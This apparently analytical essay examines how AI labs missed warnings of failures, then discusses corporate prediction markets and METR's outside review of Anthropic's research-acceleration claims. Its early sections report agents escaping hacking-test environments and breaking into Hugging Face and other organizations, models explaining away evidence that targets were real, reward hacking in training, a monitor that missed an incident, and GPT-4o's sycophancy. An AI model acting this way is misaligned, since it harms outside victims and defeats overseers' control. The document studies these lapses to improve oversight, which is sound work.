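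On July 4, the agents' activity overloaded the service and it broke down. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, closed the weaknesses they knew about and informed the company that makes the software. Hacking tests resumed on July 7. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that rebuilding the service wiped the message board only as a side effect, because the leaders handling the incident did not grasp that the board existed or why it mattered. By July 8, the agents had built another board and were back on the internet. They broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13.

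Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether the attack had affected its own data. A new alert on July 19 led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and on July 20 they connected the two events.

This account of May and June comes largely from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of July 7–13, so their review did not cover the earlier warnings.

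OpenAI's training records also contained warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting weaknesses in their surroundings. OpenAI didn't discover that this behavior had become more common during one training run until it reviewed the records after the incident.

The test's unsolved tasks were another clue. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and the test's creators had said that some might be impossible. Agents that were stuck tended to turn to riskier methods, and 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that had been solved. To someone measuring ability, though, an unsolved task doesn't look like a fault and may even seem useful, since it keeps the test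 from becoming saturated.

### An open connection at Anthropic

Anthropic began checking its own hacking tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and had found three incidents by the next day. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how models that had been told they were in a simulation without internet access reached the real internet and broke into real organizations' systems. The cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments. Neither company had noticed the incidents, nor had the two victims Anthropic could reach.

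Reading test runs at random would probably not have revealed the problem. Only six of the 141,006 runs reviewed involved these attacks, so someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of them. Testing whether the machines could reach the internet would have exposed the fault without anyone reading the runs. Anthropic lists that test among the measures that it or Irregular could have taken. Each company may have assumed that the other had done it.

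The July search also left out a set of runs, which Anthropic's staff came across in August while gathering records for METR. These runs contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records, including many that had nothing to do with hacking, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. Anthropic found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

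In a September letter to Anthropic, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He also asked whether anyone had seen unexpected network traffic before July 23, and who was responsible for reviewing the network logs. Answers to these questions would show whether Anthropic lost a warning, as OpenAI did, or had nobody watching, which are failures that need different fixes.

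### A filter that made no noise

The gap in Anthropic's biology filters lasted longer than any of these. The Next Web reports that a setting meant only for internal use had reached the platforms where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. The setting turned off both the blocking of dangerous requests and the logging. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced the 133 million unfiltered exchanges. Many of the outside vendors that vetted these people could not have screened out even a low-skilled attacker.

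The absence of alerts should have looked odd, though it could have meant either that the filter was off or that nobody was misusing the model. A model that Anthropic later used to search the conversations flagged 1,197 of them as high risk, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or from people testing the safeguards. A working filter would probably have raised hundreds of alerts over the eleven months. Anyone who expected that many could have asked why there were none, even if they trusted every contractor.

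The February 2026 risk report left out the contractor platforms, so nobody writing it was likely to ask about them. By then the gap was about nine months old, and checking the listed safeguards more carefully would not have revealed it.

### Good numbers and uneasy testers

GPT-4o is a less dangerous case, in which OpenAI considered a warning but overrode it. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated the model, which then ran ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic, flattering people and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published a week later, OpenAI explained that the update had done well in its standard tests and that users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had only their impressions to weigh against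 the favorable results, and it went ahead. It began withdrawing the update three days after release and called the decision to release it a mistake.

The model's sycophancy probably accounted for some of the favorable figures. People tend to enjoy flattery, at least briefly, so sycophancy can look like an improvement in a trial that measures whether users like a model. OpenAI had also used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and it thought this had weakened the signals that kept sycophancy in check.

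### How well does the behavioral theory fit?

Much of what happened fits problemistic search, in which people look for information only after a failure and close to where it appeared. When a service broke down at OpenAI on July 4, the company investigated that service. Staff repaired it and restarted the tests, but did not work out why agents had been attacking it or what else they might attack.

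Anthropic's search fits Cyert and March's theory more loosely, because another company's failure prompted it and they were mainly concerned with a firm's own failures. But it did follow the order they predicted, in which firms search near the problem first and widen the search if that fails. Anthropic started close to OpenAI's incident, giving extra scrutiny to two standard hacking tests because the incident had involved one of them, although Anthropic's own incidents turned up in exercises that Irregular had built. It looked far beyond hacking tests only after it learned that the first search had missed something.

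The earliest warnings at OpenAI do not fit the theory of problemistic search, because the team in May and the responders in June noticed the message board before anything had broken. What they knew did not reach the people who later had to decide, so Ocasio's account of how firms distribute attention explains these weeks better.

The labs also worked quickly once they were looking. Anthropic needed one day to find incidents that had gone unnoticed for up to three months. When an outside tip in April 2026 revealed that a few contractors had gained unauthorized access to its models, it contained the most capable of those models within 90 minutes, though the route had been open for several weeks. The labs' staff clearly had the skill to find and fix the problems, but for most of the time nobody had told them where to look.

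The evidence for sequential attention is weaker. In early July, OpenAI got its tests running again within two days, then after the break-in it stopped them and slowed its research for the sake of security. That looks like pursuing one goal and then the other. But a company that had weighed both goals all along would also have slowed down once it learned what its agents could do. Telling these explanations apart would require records of what managers discussed before the incident. GPT-4o is a counterexample, since OpenAI had both the testers' doubts and the users' approval at the same time and gave the approval more weight.

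### Four rival explanations

Labs may have overlooked some hazards because they were too new to foresee. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack the first known case of a group of automated agents going on the offensive without authorization. Novelty is a good explanation for why the test environment was too weak, but a poor one for the decision to resume testing on July 7, because OpenAI's staff had already come across the message board at least twice by then.

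Ordinary engineering error explains the open internet connection and the misapplied setting. Every large software company makes mistakes like these, and no arrangement of meetings will prevent them all, but an organization can influence how long they last. Mowshowitz objects less to the filter gap itself than to how long such mistakes last and on what scale. Still, faults that cause no visible trouble can last for years even in well-run companies.

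Too few people may also have been on duty. June 27 was a Saturday, and July 5 was the Sunday of a holiday weekend. On-call teams at such times are often small and may hesitate to stop a colleague's work. But July 19 was also a Sunday, and that time responders had traced the activity and connected it to Hugging Face by the next day. Neither company has published staffing figures that would show whether understaffing contributed.

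Hindsight is the most serious of these objections. OpenAI says that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight", and it already knew what to look for when it tuned the monitors that found the worrying trend in its training records. Suppose that the on-call staff had dealt with 40 earlier alerts from hacking tests, all of them harmless. A standard rule of thumb is to add one imaginary harmless case and one imaginary dangerous case to the record, which gives a 1 in 42 chance, or 2.4%, that the next alert is dangerous. Under the costs assumed earlier, precautions are worthwhile only above 5%, so letting the test run would have been a reasonable decision even though it turned out badly.

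However, that calculation counts every alert that led to no harm as evidence of safety, even though some of those alerts may have been near misses.

### Learning from near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz suggested that organizations can learn about disasters they have hardly ever experienced by examining each event in far more detail, from several points of view, and by treating near misses as if they were additional experience. They warned that near misses are ambiguous. When two aircraft almost collide, an airline can conclude that collisions are a real danger or that its pilots are good at avoiding them.

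People often treat a near miss as a success. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, participants judged the manager of a space mission who had made questionable decisions, such as not investigating a possible design flaw. The decisions were the same in every version, but the mission either went well, ran into trouble from the flaw and was saved by luck, or failed. Participants rated the lucky manager about the same as the successful one, and rated the manager of the failed mission worse.

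In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm that might damage it. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive, even though everyone had the same information about the probability of damage. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the earlier escapes had made the same odds feel less dangerous. No real spacecraft were at stake in these exercises, so the effect could be weaker among engineers who would have to answer for a loss. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later found that people became more cautious when the description of a near miss reminded them how close the disaster had come.

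A harmless escape can be good news, but usually about only part of the risk, and staff who consider only that part will be reassured. Suppose they put the chance of agents escaping from a test at 1% a month, and think it equally likely that an escape causes serious harm 10% of the time or 50% of the time. The monthly risk of serious harm is 1% × 30%, or 0.3%. If agents then escape and do no harm, the 10% figure becomes more likely, and the chance that the next escape causes serious harm falls from 30% to about 24%. But the escape also shows that the environment is weaker than staff believed. If they raise the monthly chance of an escape to 10%, the monthly risk of serious harm becomes 2.4%, eight times what it was.

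OpenAI's decisions of June 27 and July 7 look like this kind of mistake, though its staff may have had reasons that the company has not published. Anthropic handled the filter gap better. It raised its February rating even though it had found no clear misuse, and it said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed.

AI labs can also learn from near misses by restarting a model from a recorded moment to see what else it might have done. March and colleagues could only imagine such replays, and an airline can't fly the same near collision again. In July, Anthropic said that one reason for cautious optimism was that the newest of its three models had stopped attacking once it identified its target as real, though it warned that three incidents were too few to support firm conclusions. When Anthropic later reran that model from points in the same record, the model kept attacking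 most of the time, so it had probably stopped the first time by luck.

In that later assessment, Anthropic also withdrew part of its first diagnosis. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model misalignment. After the reruns and other tests, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that the systems were real. It said it had relied too much on the models' own statements because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

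### Disclosures and repairs

Outsiders know about most of these failures because the labs chose to disclose them. OpenAI published the dates on which its staff had missed warnings. Anthropic disclosed a filter gap that it seems no outsider could have discovered. Mowshowitz thought somewhat better of Anthropic after reading its August report, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad but had not expected the company to reveal them. Relying on voluntary disclosure makes comparisons between labs unreliable, because a lab that has disclosed nothing may have better procedures or may not have looked for failures.

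OpenAI is centralizing its incident response and building a tool that can stop every test of a given type, which might have made the June 27 decision easier to reverse. Anthropic has set requirements that outside partners must meet before running unreleased models without safeguards, and has added a test whose only solution lies outside the permitted systems.

Some of these repairs are themselves problemistic search, since they close routes that models have already used. Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old incidents, which is a fair test of whether they would have helped. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior, but those that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most worrying incident, because the monitor also classified the model's claim to be in a simulation as true.

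METR wants labs to go further by logging such incidents systematically and investigating the worst ones more deeply, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. A complete log would include alerts that led to no further problems, so staff deciding whether to stop a test could check how often similar alerts had preceded something worse.

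## Do prediction markets and outside forecasters do better?

Some of OpenAI's staff had seen the agents' message board weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, but the people who restarted the tests did not understand why it mattered. A prediction market is one way to work around such gaps. Employees bet on future events, so anyone who knows something relevant can change the forecast without going through a manager. A company can also ask outside forecasters, who know less about its models but have no stake in launching them.

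### How trades become a probability

In the simplest kind of prediction market, as Wolfers and Zitzewitz explain, a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract costs 30 cents, anyone who thinks the event is more than 30% likely expects to profit by buying, and anyone who thinks it is less likely than that expects to profit by selling. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, so the price is a rough group estimate of the event's probability.

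Small markets often rely on software that is always willing to trade. A common rule, which the economist Robin Hanson devised, sets the price at

price = 1 / (1 + e^(−n/b))

where n is the number of Yes contracts the software has sold minus the number of No contracts, and b controls how far each trade moves the price.

Suppose a lab opens a market on whether a model will cross a hacking threshold by June, with b = 100 and play money. The price starts at 0.50. Staff who have seen only the model's test score buy 85 more No contracts than Yes contracts, and the price falls to 0.30. A tester who has read the records of failed attempts thinks the chance is 60% and buys 60 Yes contracts for about 22 tokens, which raises the price to 0.44. The tester gets 60 tokens if the model crosses the threshold and loses the 22 tokens if it doesn't. The tester's knowledge affects the forecast even if nobody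 finds the tester's report in an appendix, but managers can't learn from the price what the tester saw.

### Google, Ford and Firm X

Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied markets at Google, Ford and an anonymous basic materials company they call Firm X. Google let all its employees trade, mostly on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals. Ford invited staff from relevant departments to predict weekly vehicle sales and the popularity of new features. At Firm X, 57 hand-picked employees traded mainly on outside events, such as commodity prices and elections.

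Cowgill and Zitzewitz's 2013 draft compares the markets' errors with those of the companies' experts:

| Company | Forecast | Expert forecast | Market's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Weekly sales | Official company forecast | 26% lower |
| Google | Demand for products | Ranges an expert chose as equally likely | 27% lower |
| Firm X | Economic figures | Ranges an expert chose as equally likely | 8% lower |
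| Firm X | Economic figures | An expert's midpoint | 9% lower |

Squaring the errors makes these gains look bigger than they are. At Ford, a 26% lower squared error means a typical error about 14% smaller. Ford is the only case in which the market competed with a formal forecast that the company used for planning. With 78 forecasts, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The experts at Google and Firm X were only helping to set up the markets and may not have tried as hard.

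*Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), an earlier study of the same markets, found that Google's traders were too optimistic. In markets with two possible outcomes, they priced the one that was better for Google at 46% on average, about 26 points more than those contracts turned out to be worth. The bias was strongest in markets on whether projects would finish on time. It was too small to detect in markets on product quality and demand, and traders leaned toward pessimism about news from outside the company.

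That pattern resembles the illusion of control that Durand measured in French manufacturers, since people were most optimistic about what they and their colleagues controlled. Firm X's traders, who bet on things they could not influence, showed almost no bias. Some Google employees may also have bet on their own projects to impress management, but mood better explains why optimism rose and fell with Google's share price. When the shares rose 2%, prediction market prices for good outcomes were 3 to 4 points higher.

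People working on a project and their friends made about 10% of the trades and tended to take the optimistic side. Longer-serving engineers at headquarters, who knew the company well but mostly had no stake in the project, bet against them and made money. If AI labs are similar, engineers who understand a safeguard but did not build it may be the best people to forecast whether it will hold.

The biases at Google and in Ford's sales market had largely disappeared by the end of the periods studied. Experienced traders bet against these biases, and people who kept losing tended to stop trading. Ford's market in new features had no time to improve this way. In the 15 days for which Cowgill and Zitzewitz have data, its traders badly overestimated features that their colleagues felt lukewarm about.

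### Neighbors who bet alike

The Google data also show how beliefs spread within a building. Cowgill and colleagues matched trades with the exact location of each trader's desk. People who shared an office held the most similar positions, and positions became less similar as the distance between desks on the same floor increased. People on different floors of the same building traded no more similarly than people in different cities.

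Google (2008) reported that employees' trades began to match soon after they began sitting near each other. Google's American employees moved offices about every 90 days, so the researchers could compare the same people before and after a move. This helped separate the effect of sitting together from the possibility that like-minded people chose to do so. Professional ties, shared email lists and working in the same part of the company also mattered, though less, while most demographic similarities did not.

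This is unusually direct evidence that an organization's layout shapes what its people believe. It does not show that neighbors made each other more accurate, because they can pass on rumors as well as facts. Traders were also more likely than other employees to be programmers. Midas Oracle's *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* quotes the researchers' caution that many of the questions had little to do with people's main jobs. Staff might share information about their main work more deliberately.

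Shared beliefs also make a group's agreement less informative. If n people's errors have the same variance and each pair has correlation r, averaging their forecasts is only as good as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With ten people and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1.8 forecasts. A lab that polls ten testers from one room may learn slightly less than from two testers who never talk to each other. Seating biology and cybersecurity testers on separate floors could make their views more independent, but could also stop either group from hearing about a problem that concerns both.

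### Why companies stop listening

Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland (2021), in *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, point out that even an accurate market has negligible impact if it changes no decisions. Google's first market changed at least one. The company had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive, and traders gave it little chance of succeeding the next quarter. Another executive joked about the forecast at a company meeting and then announced changes to the plan, and Google made the hire that quarter.

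Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior management had a market shut down or restricted after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects became a well-known debacle. The managers may have disliked having an early measure of their own failure, or they may have already known about the problems and wanted to protect morale. In either case, companies need to protect markets from managers who are embarrassed by the forecasts, much as they need to protect testers who dissent.

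Google's first prediction market wound down because its founders left and nobody really knew what to do with it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Dan Schwarz, then an employee, built a second one in 2020. More than 10,000 employees made over 175,000 predictions in about a year, but Google staff who spoke to the blog saw no sign that executives took much notice of it when making decisions. Employees used it most often to guess when they would have to return to the office.

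Schwarz attributes the difficulty to management rather than accuracy. In *The death and life of prediction markets at Google*, a Hacker News discussion started by the user mfro, he quotes his own essay, in which he argues that forecasts of a company's own progress are hard to act on, partly for operational reasons and partly because of the "moral mazes" its managers face. He writes that forecasts about competitors avoid nearly all of these difficulties. For example, a forecast that a rival will release a stronger model in March doesn't imply that anyone at the company is behind schedule.

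That suggests forecasting rivals' progress would be an easy place for an AI lab to start, since their progress affects how soon it needs its own safeguards. But the forecasts that matter most to a lab's safety concern its own models and procedures, where Schwarz expects the most resistance.

### Markets inside AI labs

Very little is public about prediction markets at AI labs. *Prediction markets* (Kubinec, 2025) cites a report by The Information that Google and Anthropic have both built internal markets where employees bet play money on questions such as when a team will finish a project. Neither company appears to have said whether staff can bet on dangerous capabilities, or to have published how accurate its markets are on them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic's traders disagreed with the 16 people it surveyed about Opus 4.6.

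A market would avoid two of that survey's faults, because traders can express any probability and nobody follows up only with those who give worrying answers. But a badly worded question makes a market fail just as it does a survey. Schwarz told Collier, in *Behind the scenes*, that writing, settling and administering good questions is one of the main bottlenecks in forecasting, and Google needed a team of moderators to rewrite employees' questions.

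### What outside forecasters got wrong about AI

Google DeepMind was early to use outside forecasters. For *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Mary Phuong and colleagues had professional forecasters predict when models would do well on the company's tests of dangerous abilities. The median dates ranged from 2025 to 2029, depending on the ability. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro set off Google DeepMind's early warning for cyberattacks, and in September 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. The comparison is rough because those judgments used other tests, but progress in hacking, at least, came toward the early end of the range.

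In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a second panel, made up of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests), about epidemics that people cause, deliberately or by accident. The median expert put the yearly chance of such an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most experts did not expect AI to do this before 2030, but tests showed that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by the spring of 2025.

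Getting the date wrong can distort the risk estimate. Someone who accepted both figures but saw only a 10% chance that AI had reached that level would put the yearly risk at 0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 1.5%, or 0.42%. The same person should more than triple that estimate, to 1.5%, after learning of o3's result. The experts may still be right about how a capability would affect the world, though no one can check that yet. They also thought strong safeguards on models and on orders for synthetic DNA could bring the risk back down to about 0.4%, a conditional forecast that a lab or a government could use.

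Benjamin Todd's October 2026 essay *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* scores 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

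These results favor insiders, but they cover one short period in which nearly everything happened faster than expected. Company leaders have predicted rapid progress for years and gain when investors believe them. In a boom, people who habitually make extreme predictions will look skilled, as Denrell and Fang showed. Most of the forecasts were also about progress rather than harm, and a leader who correctly predicts how fast models improve can still be wrong about whether the company's filters will hold.

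Public prediction markets have not filled the gap. In Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026), Schwarz analyzed thousands of questions on Polymarket and Kalshi, the two largest sites. He found them useful for monitoring known risks but not for detecting new ones, because a story has to be big before it attracts enough traders. Just before the Omicron variant of the coronavirus hit, one market gave a 3% chance that German cases would exceed a certain level, and they then did. Schwarz considers the markets on AI too poor to guide decisions, and told Collier that even the best forecasters do not do much better than chance on AI questions. He now runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasting as an alternative, so he stands to gain if people think the markets fall short.

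Outside forecasts of labs' announcements are easier to settle but less useful. In December 2025, according to The Information, traders on Polymarket and Kalshi put the chance that OpenAI would announce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as a person, in the following year at 11% to 15%. That depends on what OpenAI chooses to announce as well as on what it has built. In October 2026, FutureSearch (2026) estimated about a 31% chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing a threshold for automated AI research by the end of 2027. This forecast has a usable number and a deadline, which the labs' own warnings have mostly lacked, but Google DeepMind decides both whether its model has crossed the threshold and whether to say so.

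Even a public announcement may not settle a forecasting question. After OpenAI said in September that it had developed an "automated research intern", FutureSearch estimated only a 43% chance that the milestone had been met, because the question required the system to be autonomous.

### Independence and inside knowledge

Outsiders and insiders make different mistakes, so combining their forecasts can help even if the outsiders are less accurate. Suppose a lab's staff forecast a model's score on a dangerous-capability test. Their forecasts are 10 points too low on average, with random errors that are typically 5 points. Outsiders' forecasts have no bias, but their random errors are typically 15 points. The average of the two forecasts is 5 points too low, with random errors of about 8 points.

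| Forecast | Bias | Random error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab staff | −10 | 5 | 11.2 |
| Outsiders | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Average of the two | −5 | 7.9 | 9.4 |

(The total is the square root of bias² + random error².)

The gain disappears if both groups lean the same way. If the outsiders were also 10 points too low, the average would have a typical error of 12.7, worse than the staff's own. Todd's results suggest that both groups have usually been too low in recent forecasts of capability, and outsiders more so. For those forecasts, a lab probably gains more from asking staff on other teams, who have seen the latest model but have no stake in its release. Google's profitable traders were people of this kind.

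Outsiders should be more valuable for forecasts of harm. Epidemiologists and bank security staff know things about the world that AI researchers don't, and they don't need to guess what a model can do if the lab tells them. A lab could give a panel its test results and ask for the chance of serious harm with and without each safeguard. The panel's estimates would still depend on the lab's results being right, so only its judgment of what harm would follow from them would be independent. AI forecasters may eventually do this work cheaply, but a lab that used its own model to forecast that model's dangers would lose this independence too.

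### Why hazards are hard to bet on

Markets improve when traders win and lose often, but catastrophes are so rare that the same process can make a market less accurate. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 2% a year and the market price is 1%. There is about an 82% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, so traders who bet against one will probably keep winning even though the price is too low. Traders who judge the risk correctly lose a little each year that passes without one, and may conclude that they are bad at forecasting and leave. The same kind of selection removed the bias at Google, but results there arrived every quarter.

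Distant payoffs also discourage people from correcting a price that is too high. If a contract that pays $1 in the event of a catastrophe within ten years costs 2 cents, someone who is certain that none will occur must tie up 98 cents to earn 2. That return, about 0.2% a year, is less than a savings account would pay. People who expect a catastrophe have less reason to buy, because they might not be around to collect or might have little use for the money.

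Astral Codex Ten discusses one proposed solution, a chain of markets in which traders bet on the price in a later market. The payoff arrives sooner, but traders have to predict each other. Ford later ran feature markets that paid according to the final market price. Cowgill and Zitzewitz left these out of their analysis and call such markets beauty contests, meaning that their prices can settle at more than one level regardless of the facts. If everyone expects everyone else to price a risk at 1%, pricing it at 1% is profitable even if the risk is 5%.

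A better substitute is an earlier event that the lab can observe. Ford's first feature markets paid out based on focus group results, since waiting for car sales would have taken years. A lab could let staff bet on how many staged attacks will get past a filter this quarter, or whether an agent will reach the internet from a test environment by June. These questions settle quickly, and some near misses are common enough to provide a record. The prices would still not measure how likely a near miss is to become a disaster.

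Secrecy limits who can trade. If a lab opens a market called "Will the new model reach Critical by September?", every participant learns that the lab thinks it might. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, has said that the company most wanted probabilities on matters so sensitive that anyone who saw the market would become an insider under securities law. Google's markets left out the goals most relevant to its share price, such as advertising revenue. Anthropic, which filed to sell shares to the public in 2026, would face the same problem with any market on whether a dangerous capability will delay a release.

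Restricting the market to a few trusted people may reduce accuracy less than one would expect. Firm X had only 57 traders, but they made more than 200 trades each on average, and their prices were well calibrated from the start. But they were forecasting events outside the firm, and a small group that works in the same room on the same model would have fewer independent views to combine.

Insiders may be tempted to trade on secrets in public markets. The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* reported that four accounts made over $13,000 in December 2025 by betting on the timing of an OpenAI release. According to Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026*, American authorities charged a Google engineer in May 2026 over alleged bets that used confidential company data. Companies have been extending their confidentiality rules to cover such bets. These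 rules protect secrets and keep markets fair, but they also exclude the people who know most about a lab's hazards.

Traders can also try to change the outcome. In the Hacker News discussion, one commenter worried that employees would slow a project down because they had bet on its being late. Schwarz argued in the same discussion that small stakes are enough to attract traders, and that people who have studied corporate markets have found no evidence of manipulation. That is reassuring for launch dates, but a lab should be more careful with hazards, since it would be perverse to reward a tester when a safeguard fails if the tester could quietly weaken it. The lab could instead award prizes for accuracy over many questions, so that testers would not gain enough from any single failure to make causing it worthwhile.

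If engineers fix a filter because traders warned that it might fail, the traders who were right lose their bets. Conditional markets avoid this by canceling all trades if the condition isn't met. A lab could open one market on how many attacks will succeed if it releases the model with the current filter, and another on how many will succeed if it adds a second filter. It would settle only the market that matched its decision. Schwarz reports that Metaculus, a forecasting site where he used to work, has tried conditional forecasts but that potential users did not adopt them.

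## Does outside review correct a lab's forecast?

An outside reviewer can read some of a lab's evidence and check whether the lab's forecast follows from it, whereas outside forecasters usually have to guess what evidence the lab has. The clearest test so far is METR's review of what Anthropic wrote about automated research in August 2026.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August risk report, which covers the period up to July 15, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems.

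METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. According to Brinsa, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator. It thought that describing this as about double would have informed readers better than describing it as less than double.

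The difference between 1.97 and 2 is small. In the earlier example, where effective scale normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at a pace of 2 and 76-fold at a pace of 1.97.

Anthropic's public wording matched its central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to 2. Suppose its staff's beliefs followed a bell curve centered on 1.9 with a standard deviation of 0.3. They would then put the chance that the true figure was above 2 at 37%, while someone who read only the public sentence might put it at 5%. If the figure was above 2, the staff's squared error would be 0.40 and the reader's 0.90.

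In its November review, METR accepted Anthropic's forecast that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had privately considered the same possibility, so the review did more to correct the public's understanding than the company's.

The correction also came late. METR published it 83 days after the risk report and 16 weeks after the period the report covered. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old pace, it made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it would previously have made in about 32.

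Five days after METR published, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. The order of events suggests that METR had some influence, but Anthropic had already told investors to expect this, so it may have reached the same conclusion without METR.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR reviewed the risk report as part of a larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29. They conducted about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

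Anthropic also gave METR the scores of unreleased models and the dates on which most employees got access to them. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) When the recent internal models were included, the estimated speed-up rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and a single jump no longer fit the data.

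METR had limited access. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself. It worked from records and what staff told it.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and the benchmark evidence alone allows a wide range of answers:

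| Basis for the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024–October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's capability index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other assumptions about the tests' difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, including evidence the public cannot see | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

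The 95% interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of which models to include and the assumptions about difficulty, even though METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

Comparing Anthropic with other developers can lower the estimated acceleration, as an invented example shows. Suppose Anthropic's index score rose by 10 points a year until October 2025 and by 19 points in the following year, or 1.9 times as fast. If the normal pace before October 2025, estimated from other companies' models, was closer to 13.6 points a year, the same 19 points is only 1.4 times as fast. METR offers two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks,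 in which case their scores are a poor standard for judging Anthropic's.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace had doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a larger role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, while another named hiring as probably the biggest factor.

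Even a confirmed doubling would not quite settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. The threshold compares the current pace with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and progress during METR's comparison period may have been slower than that rate. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, nonetheless thinks Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

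The study seems to have changed the reviewers' views at least as much as the company's. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted one of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Both had followed the subject closely from outside, so access to internal evidence probably matters more here than general expertise.

### The missing evidence

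Readers have to take much of the study on trust. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

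Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, conceded that the redactions would make the study harder for outsiders to verify. He defended them, saying the hidden details have commercial value and could help rivals speed up their own work. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and told readers they had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

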